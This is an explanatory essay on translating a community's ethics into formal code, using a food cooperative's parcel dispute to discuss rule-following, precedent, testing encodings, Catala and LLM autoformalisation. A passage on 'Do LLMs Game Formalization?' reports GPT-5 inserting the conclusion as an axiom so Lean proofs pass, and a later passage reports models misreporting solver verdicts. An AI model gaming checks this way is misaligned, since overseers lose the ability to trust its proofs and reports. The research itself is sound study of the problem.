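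The encoder could replace "manipulation" with narrower questions, such as whether the volunteer said anything false or kept asking after Ben refused. These are easier to answer, but they might still miss a tone of voice that made refusal feel shameful. Other terms cause little trouble. For example, the cooperative can check its records to see who worked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a similar division in law, where Australian commentators hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that a human should decide anything that needs judgement. The cooperative could divide its rules in the same way, but it would then automate mainly the parts that people seldom argue about.

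### Going on in the same way

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general doubt about whether any written rule determines how it should be applied. In Seo and Thorson's version of his example, a teacher shows a child the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks the child to continue. The child correctly writes 12, 14, 16, 18, 20. When asked to start again at 1000, the child writes 1000, 1004, 1008 and insists that the rule was always to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that, which is consistent with the child's earlier answers.

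Seo and Thorson argue that writing a rule as a computer program doesn't settle what it means, because the programmer has to follow the rules of the programming language, and the same question arises about those. The machine can also break down, and people can call its output a mistake only if they have some other standard to judge it by. Wittgenstein locates that standard in a community's continuing practice. *Metis AI* (2026) quotes his remark that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation.

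For the cooperative, this means that the rule "those who worked have first claim" gets its meaning partly from how members teach, apply and correct it. Suppose they have only applied it to shifts in the store, and someone then spends a weekend repairing the website. Whether this is "work" in the same sense depends on what the members go on to accept, and their past decisions don't settle it.

However, the argument may prove too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about particularists who rely on Wittgenstein, since the same reasoning applies wherever people use concepts. It applies to addition, yet calculators are still very useful. They rarely depart from the practice because almost everyone agrees on how to continue adding 2. But Seo and Thorson point out that for ethical rules there may be no agreed community whose practice could serve as the standard.

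Practice also changes over time. One member might spend a winter nursing a parent, and the others might gradually start to treat such care as work without ever voting on it. If their rules were on paper, they would read "work" more broadly, but the program would keep counting only shifts. Drechsler and Plump recommend keeping numbered versions of an ethical specification, which would show when the cooperative changed its rule, but someone first has to notice that the members' view has changed.

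### The Specification Trap

Spizzirri, in *The Specification Trap* (2026), combines several of these difficulties into one argument about AI. The paper dates from December 2025, with a revision in April 2026. Its target is any method that has an AI pursue a fixed formal statement of human values, whether that is a set of written principles or a score learned from people's choices. The argument has three parts:

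- **The is-ought gap.** Like Kim and colleagues, Spizzirri argues that records of choices can't show what anyone ought to do. The same choice can express a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and more records of the same kind won't settle which.
- **Value pluralism.** Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to find. A system can store them separately, but when it acts it needs hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision.
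- **The extended frame problem.** The original frame problem is how a reasoning system can tell what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Spizzirri's version is that a powerful system changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit. For example, an assistant may learn to ask for explicit consent, and then become so trusted that people approve things they would once have refused. "Consent" now covers two different things, and the encoding can't distinguish them.

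Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine each other. For instance, keeping several values separate accommodates pluralism, but it assumes that each value keeps its meaning, which conflicts with the extended frame problem. Spizzirri acknowledges that this doesn't prove every fixed encoding must fail.

The first part is a weaker objection to an encoding that only aims to be faithful, since the members can explain an ambiguous choice. The second matters mostly when a program has to act alone. Spizzirri objects that people can't make every decision for a widely used AI, but people at a shop can decide what to do about one disputed parcel. The third is harder to answer, even on this small scale. Once the program gives priority to anyone listed as hungry, members have a reason to get themselves listed early, in case food runs out. The encoding itself gradually changes the meaning of "hungry"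 to "has reported being hungry".

### Would regular revision be enough?

Spizzirri objects only to specifications that stop changing in response to what they govern. This can happen in four ways: the system's internal settings are frozen, its objective is fixed, human oversight ends or becomes a formality, or its concepts are fixed. A system counts as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed. Under Spizzirri's proposed alternative, open specification, a system would keep revising both through contact with people and with the consequences of its actions. Spizzirri leaves the design and testing to later papers, and leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

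By this standard, a cooperative that revised its code every month would still fall short. Spizzirri describes periodic retraining as replacing "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", and the cooperative's program would likewise follow fixed rules with fixed concepts between meetings.

But the members can change the program's ontology as well as its data, for example by replacing "hungry" with one term for people who report hunger and another for people someone has checked on. The concepts are then fixed inside the program, but the cooperative can still revise them. Spizzirri also accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and a program that suggests who should get a parcel fits that description. Regular revision therefore seems good enough for this program, provided that members check its suggestions and can overrule them between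 meetings. The case for regular revision is much weaker when a system acts on its own and changes its surroundings faster than people can meet.

Openness to change also carries risks. Spizzirri warns that a system's values might drift from human ones, or that someone might manipulate their development, and that either could be hard to detect. Ben would also find it harder to challenge a rule that kept rewriting itself.

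### Keeping cases beside rules

Lawyers have worked with vague rules for centuries. According to Caputo, Hart held that a general rule becomes more definite as courts apply it. Each decision becomes a precedent, and later courts decide new cases by comparing them with earlier ones. Cass Sunstein adds that judges can agree on a result while disagreeing about the theory behind it. Caputo suggests using this approach when people choose principles for an AI. A language model would generate examples of each principle being applied, and people would mark the ones that match what they meant.

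A language for a community's ethics could store such decisions alongside its rules. In one of Horty's models, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets it out, a precedent has three parts: the facts, the reason the judge found sufficient, and the outcome. The cooperative's first entry might read:

```
facts     for Asha: hungry, has a small child
          for Ben:  worked, was promised the parcel
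reason    hungry
outcome   Asha
```

The decision ranks hunger above work and a promise combined. Suppose Cara, who is hungry but has no child, later wants a parcel that the cooperative promised to Dev, who did not work. The precedent requires the members to choose Cara, because she is hungry, as Asha was, and Dev has only the promise in his favor. But if the cooperative had promised Dev the parcel to make up for an earlier mistake, that would be a new reason, and the members could decide either way. Their decision would become the second entry.

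If the members agreed on Asha but not on why, they could enter both facts in her favour as the reason. The precedent would then bind them only in later cases with both a hungry member and a small child, so they would be free to choose between Cara and Dev.

To work in this way, the language would need several features that a plain list of rules lacks:

- separate places for the facts, the reason and the outcome
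- a record of who decided and when, with a method for handling conflicting precedents and decisions made in ignorance of an earlier one
- a way to add new kinds of fact, such as a promise that corrects a mistake
- "undecided" as a possible answer, which sends the case back to the members.

Using cases would not remove every cause of unfaithfulness. Somebody still has to judge that Cara is hungry. Horty's model also assigns each fact to one side, so Ben's morning with the stomach bug would need its own entry, separate from ordinary work. Dancy would reject assigning facts this way. Caputo has not tested the plan to generate examples, and worries that a language model would produce mostly typical ones, when the borderline ones are the most informative.

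Heydari and Leowald expect open texture to shrink as precedents accumulate, because fewer new cases will raise a reason that nobody has weighed. This is mostly an advantage for a court. But a cooperative whose views are changing might be bound by what its members thought ten years ago, so it would also need a way to overrule its own precedents.

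## How can an encoding be tested against what people believe?

The simplest test is to run an encoding on some cases and ask the people whose ethics it encodes whether they accept the results. The food cooperative's members don't need to know formal logic to say whether they would have given the last parcel to Asha. They can also catch faults that a contradiction checker would miss, such as giving a parcel of peanut butter to someone with a peanut allergy.

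But a bad rule can give the right answer. A program that handed out parcels in alphabetical order would also choose Asha over Ben. So members should say why they agree, then try a case where their reason and the program's rule would lead to different results. Writing down their own answers before seeing the program's also helps, because some people will accept a plausible answer they would never have given on their own.

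### The arithmetic of held-out cases

Held-out cases are ones the encoder did not use when writing or adjusting the rules. Suppose the members judge 60 of them and the program agrees every time. It may still have faults that the 60 cases missed. If it goes wrong in a fraction *p* of all cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without an error is

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score on *n* cases is about 3/*n*. A program with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 60 cases the limit is a 5% error rate. The members would have to judge 300 cases to lower it to 1%. A single mismatch among the 60 cases raises the limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

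These limits hold only for cases like the ones tested. If one parcel in a hundred involves a question about telling a doctor, there is a 55% chance that 60 randomly chosen parcels include no such question. The members can add some on purpose, but the result then no longer estimates how often the program errs in an ordinary week. The cases also have to be independent, so sixty variations on Asha and Ben would provide much less evidence than sixty separate disputes. Once the encoder has changed a rule to fix a mismatch, that case is no longer held out, and the members need new cases.

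A faithful encoding can also fail the test, because people sometimes depart from their own usual view. On the controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, an encoding that captured everyone's usual view perfectly would still miss seven or eight of 60 answers. The members could answer each question twice, some days apart, and count only the questions they answered the same way both times, but the limit would then apply only to questions on which they have a settled view.

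Past decisions are another source of cases. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) checks encoded law against records of real outcomes, including which Korean firms counted as small or medium-sized. It notes that most earlier projects compared their rules with a government's own code, another calculator or the encodings themselves. Any of these may contain the same mistake as the program being tested. The cooperative's records of who received parcels would be more independent, but they show what tired volunteers did on a busy evening, which may differ from what the members believe.

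### Reading the code back

Someone can also translate the code back into prose and ask the community's members whether it is what they meant. This works best if the translator works literally and has not seen the original text. Translated literally, Singh's definition of a well-formed maxim would require that, in every world, the circumstances hold and the person does not act. A Kant scholar would have objected. A translator who knew what Singh intended might have written the intended definition and hidden the mistake.

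Catala, a programming language for statutes, makes this kind of checking part of writing the code. A lawyer and a programmer write it together, placing each piece of law beside the lines that implement it. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) contrast this with the usual practice in French government agencies, where lawyers write a prose specification and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. People they interviewed at one agency said the programmers then spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the specification means.

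Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can read Catala code. Eighteen law students, none of whom had programmed before, spent 10 minutes with a Catala version of part of the US tax code and then 15 minutes asking questions about it. The researchers had planted a bug by replacing a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to". Seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, and only two of those seven had spotted the bug. The researchers find this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but it also means that five students were willing to certify a faulty program.

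Working through one case might have helped them more than further reading. If the cooperative's code made the same mistake with "at least 24 hours without a meal", it would count a member who had just eaten as hungry and one who had fasted for two days as not hungry. Anyone shown those two results would see that something was wrong. Reading a rule back is also a poor way to find omissions, because a rule that lacks an exception still makes sense as a sentence.

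### What Catala found in French benefits

Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to encode French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. When they ran test cases through their program and the official online simulator, the results matched. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code and found an error that the test cases had missed. In overseas territories, the income cap does not apply to families with one child, but the code applied it. The simulator's developers corrected the error.

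The two programs disagree only when a family is overseas, has exactly one child and has an income above the cap. The test cases presumably included no such family, and a tester who didn't already know about the exception would have little reason to try that combination.

The team later encoded the law on housing benefits. Merigoux (2022) reports that turning 106 pages of legislation into 7,000 lines of code took 50 hours of joint work by a lawyer and a programmer, plus 120 hours of legal research and other programming. The official program was secret, so the researchers rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write housing law. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* identifies three kinds of small choice that developers make without anyone noticing: they leave something imprecise, simplify it or make it invisible.

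*CUTECat* (2024), which describes a tool for testing Catala programs automatically, warns that even a translation made by lawyers and programmers together is an interpretation and can be wrong.

### Two people encode the same text

If two people encode the same text without talking to each other, differences between their versions show where the text needed interpretation. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tried this with three legally trained coders and parts of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, the coders worked alone. In the second, they met for two hours to agree on key terms and then encoded different sections alone. The researchers measured how much of the code matched between each pair of coders, before and after removing superficial differences such as tenses and capital letters.

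| Average similarity between coders | Terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as written | 4.27% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, as written | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.86% | 38.72% |

Agreeing on terms seems to have helped a great deal, but the exact figures mean little because there were only three coders and the sections changed each week. Even with shared terms and tidied code, most of the rules did not match. Some differences are only stylistic. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, but the programs will always give the same answers. Other differences matter. For example, one coder left out the obligation where the Act says that certain factors "shall" be considered when judging whether a use is fair.

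Agreement among coders can also be misleading. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. If all three coders had settled on the single term when they met, their versions would have been more alike but would have matched the law less closely.

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) evaluated what such programs do. Fifteen teams turned a passage of US bankruptcy law into an online advice tool. The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support, and student loans that the debtor could repay without "undue hardship". A correct tool has to consider each debt separately. Only two of the fifteen did, one of the nine built by computer scientists alone and one of the six built by a computer scientist with a law student. Several teams thought that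 someone who had committed fraud could escape the resulting debt by taking out a student loan.

If we picked two of these teams at random, there would be a 74% chance that both had the structure wrong. Comparing their tools would reveal a problem if the teams had made different mistakes, but not if they had misread the passage in the same way.

The builders did not notice the errors. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists would have put their tool on a website that gives legal advice, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students would have allowed the first use, but none would have allowed the second. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked how the code worked and eventually wrote instructions in something close to code.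 These were students working for a few hours, so professional teams may well do better. A member of the cooperative should probably sit with the programmer during testing as well as at the start.

### Searching for a case that divides two encodings

Comparing what two programs do avoids the problem of style, and a computer can look for the cases on which they differ. Suppose the cooperative decides that nobody may disclose a member's hardship "except to doctors and relatives who ask". Two volunteers encode the exception:

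```
Version 1:  may tell if  doctor or (relative and asked)
Version 2:  may tell if  (doctor or relative) and asked
They differ when:        doctor and not asked
```

Each version has three yes-or-no conditions, which give eight combinations, and the versions disagree on two. Both involve a doctor who hasn't asked, whether or not the doctor is also a relative. The members can then consider a story in which someone faints in the shop and a doctor comes over but asks nothing about food. May a volunteer say that the person has not eaten for two days? Most members could answer that without having thought about whether "who ask" applies to doctors.

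*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) tests encodings of European law. Nine language models each encoded ten provisions, and one of the nine also matched the concepts across versions. A solver, a program that searches combinations of true and false, then found every pattern of facts on which two versions disagreed. About half of the 304 pairs that shared enough concepts to compare gave different answers in at least one situation. Versions that shared more of their structure were hardly more likely to agree. A model then turned 148 representative disagreements into short stories for a legal expert to judge.

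One story concerns software that infers people's race from their faces and is sold to the police. Eight of the models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act bans it, because they read an exception for law enforcement differently. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, so the method found a real ambiguity. Similarly, *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) finds that programmers could read Italy's electoral law differently and get different results from the votes cast in 2022.

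Another story, about a gym contract, exposed a plain mistake in one version. In the same case, two of the versions shared a different mistake about when a contract term counts as negotiated, and the solver can't find an error that both versions make. The cooperative's two versions both forbid telling a friend even when the person concerned has given permission. If the members think telling is fine in that case, the versions share an error of this kind. Vernie and Grabmair also did not check whether the stories matched the patterns the solver found, so an expert could have given a sensible answer about a situation other than the one the solver had found.

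Four of the ten provisions come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Vernie and Grabmair describe another project, by Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents wrote GDPR rules as conditions with exceptions. A panel of checking agents assessed the rules, and then human reviewers did. Most failures came from the choice of concepts and few from faulty logic, so a checker that tests only for contradictions would have missed most of them.

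### Without an official text or a court

People who encode laws often lack a correct answer to test their code against, even though they have a legal text and courts that can say what it means. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes that only courts can interpret a law authoritatively, and only the provisions that come up in a dispute. Witt and colleagues add that Australian courts cannot rule on hypothetical cases. If a solver finds an unusual case where two encodings of the Copyright Act give different answers, no judge will settle it until it arises in a real dispute.

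The search for dividing cases should work better in one respect for a community's ethics than for law, because the cooperative's members can settle a hypothetical case the same evening. Participants in *WeBuildAI* did something similar by hand when they went through every case on which two models of their own views disagreed. Newer ethical encodings have had less such testing. For instance, academics reviewed the exercise robot's rules, but no patients did.

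Independent encoding is harder to apply to a community's ethics. Two volunteers who encode the cooperative's ethics would start from conversations, and their versions might differ only because they had talked to different members. The members could first agree on a written statement for both volunteers to encode. Comparing their versions would then test how well the code matches the statement, but the members would still have to check the statement against what they believe.

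Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, argues that nobody can ever be sure of a formalisation, and cites debates about ethical frameworks as evidence that people may not agree on what to formalise. This objection is stronger against encoding ethics in general than against encoding what particular people believe now, because those people can at least report their beliefs. Sileno concludes that people must be able to appeal against a program's decisions and overrule them. For the cooperative, each appeal would also test the encoding, because it would provide a case that somebody thinks the program got wrong.

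In Escher and colleagues' study, five of the six mixed teams defined "undue hardship" more strictly than judges do, often because they wanted something a computer could check. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the official poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. The same is likely to happen in ethics, where someone who encodes "hungry" will also be tempted to use a number. The members should therefore test the encoding on people who fall just outside its definition but whom a kind volunteer would have helped.

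### Learning from the rule or giving in to it

When the program's answer differs from the members' judgement of a case, they can change either the rule or their judgement. The American philosopher John Rawls described this process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with their considered judgements, the ones they make calmly and without a personal stake, and look for principles that fit, revising either when the two conflict. Rawls called the state in which principles and judgements agree reflective equilibrium, though a new case can always upset it.

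An encoding helps because a program can work out what a principle implies much faster than people can by discussing it. However, it also makes judgements easier to revise than rules. A member can give up a judgement in a moment, while changing a rule may take a programmer, a new concept and another round of tests.

Giving up a judgement is sometimes a way of learning. The *WeBuildAI* volunteer who decided that an organisation's size shouldn't matter had a reason unrelated to the software. But if the members drop their duty to Ben because standard deontic logic can't represent two conflicting duties, they have let a limit of the logic decide the matter without learning anything about what they owe him.

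Many revisions fall somewhere in between. A member may say, "I accepted the rule, so I suppose I have to accept this too." That can be a good reason if the member looks at the case again and finds that the reason for the rule applies. It helps to ask whether the member could explain the new judgement to Ben without mentioning the program, and whether they still hold it a month later. The cooperative could also list every clash and record whether the members changed the rule or their judgement. If they changed their judgement in all of the last twenty clashes, the rules are probably shaping their views more than the reverse.

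The list matters for the other tests as well. If the members adjust their judgements to fit the program and then judge 60 new cases, they may well agree with it on all of them. The calculation would still give an upper limit of 5%, but that would limit how often the program departs from their current beliefs, which may differ from the beliefs they asked the volunteer to encode.

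## Can language models do the translating, and is code still needed?

Encoding the French law on housing benefits took more than 150 hours of skilled work. A food cooperative could hardly afford that, but one of its members could describe the members' beliefs to a language model and get a program within minutes. The cooperative would need a way to check whether the model had translated those beliefs correctly. Its members might also wonder why they need a program at all, if the model can interpret the description.

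### From prose to axioms

In autoformalisation, the model invents a vocabulary, writes the facts and rules as axioms, and states the question as a theorem. A proof checker such as Lean then verifies the proof. For the last parcel, a model might write:

```
axiom Person : Type
axiom asha : Person
axiom Hungry : Person → Prop
axiom ShouldGet : Person → Prop

axiom fact : Hungry asha
axiom rule : ∀ x, Hungry x → ShouldGet x

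theorem answer : ShouldGet asha := rule asha fact
```

The first four lines declare that there are people, that Asha is one of them, and that a person can be hungry or be someone who should get the parcel. The next two state that Asha is hungry and that every hungry person should get the parcel. The last line applies the rule to Asha, and Lean accepts it.

Lean would also accept a file in which the model had replaced the rule with the axiom `ShouldGet asha`, so that the theorem just repeats a premise. Lean checks only that the theorem follows from the axioms, and the model wrote both.

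### Proofs that assume their conclusion

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models take advantage of this. They gave 303 short logic problems to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has a few premises in English and a conclusion. The model had to decide whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain, and prove any "true" or "false" answer in Lean.

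At first, each model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one pass, and 87% to 99% of the results compiled. To test whether the models would distort the axioms to reach a requested answer, the researchers told them to prove "true" in one run and "false" in another. In some runs they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. A model that distorted its axioms would have proved both answers to the same problem. This happened on no more than 11 problems in any test, and errors in the problems themselves explained many of those. Far more often, the models returned a report of failure, and the researchers found no sign of systematic gaming.

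They also had another language model judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers that came with valid proofs, and it rated 95 of the translations as faithful. A valid proof from faithful axioms can't reach a wrong answer, so in each of those 95 cases the problem was ambiguous, the answer key was wrong, or the judge missed a mistranslation.

The researchers then split the task. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 still added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 attempts, apparently after its first proofs had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In another 12, it created a contradiction, from which Lean can prove anything. The researchers could catch these additions by comparing the files from the two steps.

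DeepSeek-R1 almost never added an axiom. Its mistakes were in the translation, where the checks missed them. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the Olympics, after writing in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". The expected answer was "true", so DeepSeek-R1 was marked correct.

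A model could make the same mistake with the cooperative's ethics by translating "we promised Ben the parcel" as "Ben should get the parcel". The proof would be valid and one line long, but it would leave out the question of whether hunger can override a promise.

### Can a second model catch the mistakes?

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are well behind today's best models, but more recent studies still find that faithfulness is hard to check. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a programmer who wants to sort a list. The formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Similarly, the cooperative could obey "nobody gets a parcel before a hungry member does" by giving out no parcels.

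In their tool, one model translates the formal text back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the two English versions. The researchers tested it on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in four formal languages. Some pairs were faithful, and in others one side had been deliberately changed so that the meanings no longer matched. In about a third of the pairs, the formal text had new wording but the same meaning, so a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected, so guessing would score about 50%. A single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%, while the tool scored 88% to 93%.

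When the first model could read the request, the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty translations. This supports the advice that whoever reads code back to a community should not have seen the original text. But the benefit depends on the model. With the strongest judge tested, a single call with good instructions did about as well as a version of the two-step method. Many of the faults were also easy to catch, because in two of the four languages most of the damaged texts stated the opposite of the original.

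Deciding that a translation has a fault is easier than finding all its faults. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), four experts matched phrases in 460 mathematical texts with the Lean code meant to express them, and marked where the two differed. In one example, a textbook's theorem covers vector spaces over both the real and the complex numbers, but the Lean version covers only those over the complex numbers. A reader can't see the fault without knowing how the book defined its notation earlier.

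The best of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 93% accuracy across faithful and unfaithful translations at judging whether a translation was faithful. But it found every fault in 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more faults. A member who corrected the fault such a model reported would often leave others in place.

The researchers also removed the context from some of the texts. This left 85 texts with two possible readings, and the translation was faithful to only one of them. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of these as undecidable. When the researchers supplied the context for each reading in turn, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. So it could handle either reading, but it usually picked one itself when none was specified.

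### Why ethics is harder

These tests all start from a finished text and have an answer key or labels to score against. The cooperative has four loosely worded beliefs, and no expert can supply the correct translation.

Law comes closer to this situation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with a method that needs no reference translation. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. At first, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, and up to 95% did after repairs. Exceptions were a recurring cause of failure. The model restated "this duty doesn't apply if..." as a positive rule, and then encoded the opposite of what the law meant. According to a separate language model, about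 16% of the rules that passed still seemed to have changed in meaning.

Contracts show how much a translator may have to add. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 inferences from confidentiality agreements by whether each conclusion strictly followed from the contract's words, contradicted them, or did neither. In 89 cases, earlier annotators had thought the words settled the matter, but under the stricter reading they didn't. For example, one agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that this includes speech, but that strictly follows only with an added premise that speech is one of those forms. The study's two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mainly about whether an inference needed such a premise. Language models doing the translation sometimes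 invented premises with no basis in the contract.

The premise missing from a contract is often something nobody would dispute, but in ethics it may be the main point in dispute. For example, "A promise lapses when keeping it leaves someone hungry" would fill the gap in the cooperative's beliefs, but none of the members has ever said it.

Some techniques that improve translation elsewhere could therefore make it worse here. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several formalisations of a problem, then discards any that give no answer or more than one. With this method, GPT-4 scored 78% on questions from the US law school admission test, compared with 53% for the best rival translation method. The method works because each question has exactly one right answer. If the members believe they owe the parcel to both Asha and Ben, it would discard the faithful translations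 and keep those in which the model had ranked one duty above the other.

A translator can also be biased towards finding conflicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a 2026 paper on moral argument by language models, a model extracts dilemmas from texts and encodes the two duties in each as formulas for a solver. The model is instructed to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, so a conflict the solver finds may come from the instructions rather than the text.

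### Anthropic's choice of prose

A model that can translate the cooperative's beliefs can presumably also act on them directly. The main example of this approach is *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape the values and behaviour of its model Claude. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote most of the text, which runs to 79 pages according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic lets anyone reuse it, so groups could fork it as Wolfram imagined forking code.

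*Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's earlier constitution, from 2023, as a list of short, precise rules drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Many of the rules were instructions to choose the response that best fitted a description, a format that suited automated training.

The new document mostly favours judgment over rules. Anthropic argues that rules fail to anticipate every situation and lead to bad results when people follow them rigidly where they don't serve their goal. Good judgment can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It still prefers clear rules when errors would be very serious, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments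 would give people a reason to manipulate the model. It tries to explain the rules it does set.

Claude's constitution defines "good values" as genuine care together with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than as a fixed list of correct values. Unlike a text in Wolfram's exact language, it relies on its reader to work out what follows from it. Anthropic writes the constitution and also trains Claude, the model that reads it.

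However, prose doesn't have to leave room for judgment. For an experiment, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains models on an invented constitution under which a rule is equally binding whether or not the model can see its point. Anthropic's choice of prose over code is therefore separate from its choice of judgment over rules.

### Tax returns and parcels

Some of the best recent evidence for using code comes from tax. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested models on US tax returns. Working directly from the instructions, GPT-6 got 38% of the returns exactly right, or 66% when it could search the web. When it first turned the forms and instructions into a program and ran it, it got 95% right, and 100% after correcting the program using a separate set of returns. A model that understands a rule may still apply it unreliably, and code can help even if the same model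 wrote it.

But tax forms already divide the calculation into numbered boxes, and the returns used for the corrections gave the right value for each box. The cooperative has at most a record of who got which parcel, and its hardest questions aren't calculations.

Prose handles unwritten exceptions and changes in members' views better than code does. A model given the rule "hungry people come first" would probably not give peanut butter to a member with a peanut allergy, even though nobody wrote that exception. It could also start to count nursing a parent as work when the members do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a constitution favouring judgment is, in principle, more robust when circumstances change. But the model's interpretation can also change when the members' views haven't, for example when its developer releases a new version.

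Community members can check every combination of conditions in a short coded rule before they rely on it, as with the care robot's curtain norm. With a prose charter, they can only test the model on some cases, and it may act differently the next time. The program's weakness is that its concepts may be badly defined. If its definition of "hungry" is wrong, it will apply that definition every time.

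Prose rules also make it harder to get a reliable explanation. If Ben asks why he lost the parcel, the model's answer may be fluent but not describe how it decided. Wang and colleagues told models to classify contract inferences by running a solver on formulas. Every model sometimes misreported the solver's verdict, and even the best did so in 15% of cases. Those models were weaker than today's best, but a stronger model's explanation is still not a record of its reasoning.

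Anthropic's conditions for using rules are a sensible way to divide the cooperative's beliefs between rules and judgment. The ban on disclosing hardship suits a fixed rule, because nobody can undo a disclosure and a curious neighbour might try to persuade a model to make one. Code can also count shifts. Deciding whether Asha's hunger outweighs the promise to Ben requires judgment, probably the members' own.

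### Using code to question the prose

The cooperative could also keep its ethics in English and use a formal version only to look for contradictions. This reverses Wolfram's arrangement, in which the English is only a guide.

A language model has already helped to translate law into code. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used one to help draft a Prolog program for part of the US tax code, and the corrected program detected an inconsistency in the statute. The drafts contained many errors, and the model did badly when it reasoned about the statute without the program. The statute remained the law, so bugs in the program did not affect anyone's taxes.

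Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, look for contradictions without using a formal language. They feared that translating the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, would blur the differences between "may", "should" and "must". They split the document into 405 rules in English, each with a condition and a required behaviour, and grouped rules on related subjects. A language model then checked each group for contradictions. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the contradiction.

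The model reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five. Without these demands, the same model reported 221, of which only three were real. In one of the five, a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which another program will process. One rule requires translating without comment, and another requires pointing out false premises.

Another of the five cases suggests that some logic would still have been useful. A mother describes putting her child at risk and asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mom. One rule *permits* the model to be polite to avoid making someone's self-image worse, and another forbids flattery. The rules are at odds, but a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither, because nobody has to use a permission. By the researchers' definition, this shouldn't count as a conflict. Deontic logic distinguishes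 permissions from duties, so it could have marked the difference they wanted to preserve.

The task given to the model also matters. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports that a model asked to solve a tax problem with contradictory facts computes a confident answer, but the same model reports the contradiction when asked to check the input. The cooperative should therefore ask whether its beliefs conflict before it asks who gets the parcel.

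Comparing independent readers works for prose as well as for code. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) has models from different companies apply a written policy to real conversations and treats their disagreements as signs of gaps in the policy. The models come from different companies because related models share biases.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) moves closer to code by turning Claude's constitution into 329 scoring criteria with adjustable weights. Each criterion comes with the passage it is based on, so a reader can compare the two. But the weights could bring back the cooperative's problem with splitting and merging norms, since a subject with many criteria might count for more than one with few.

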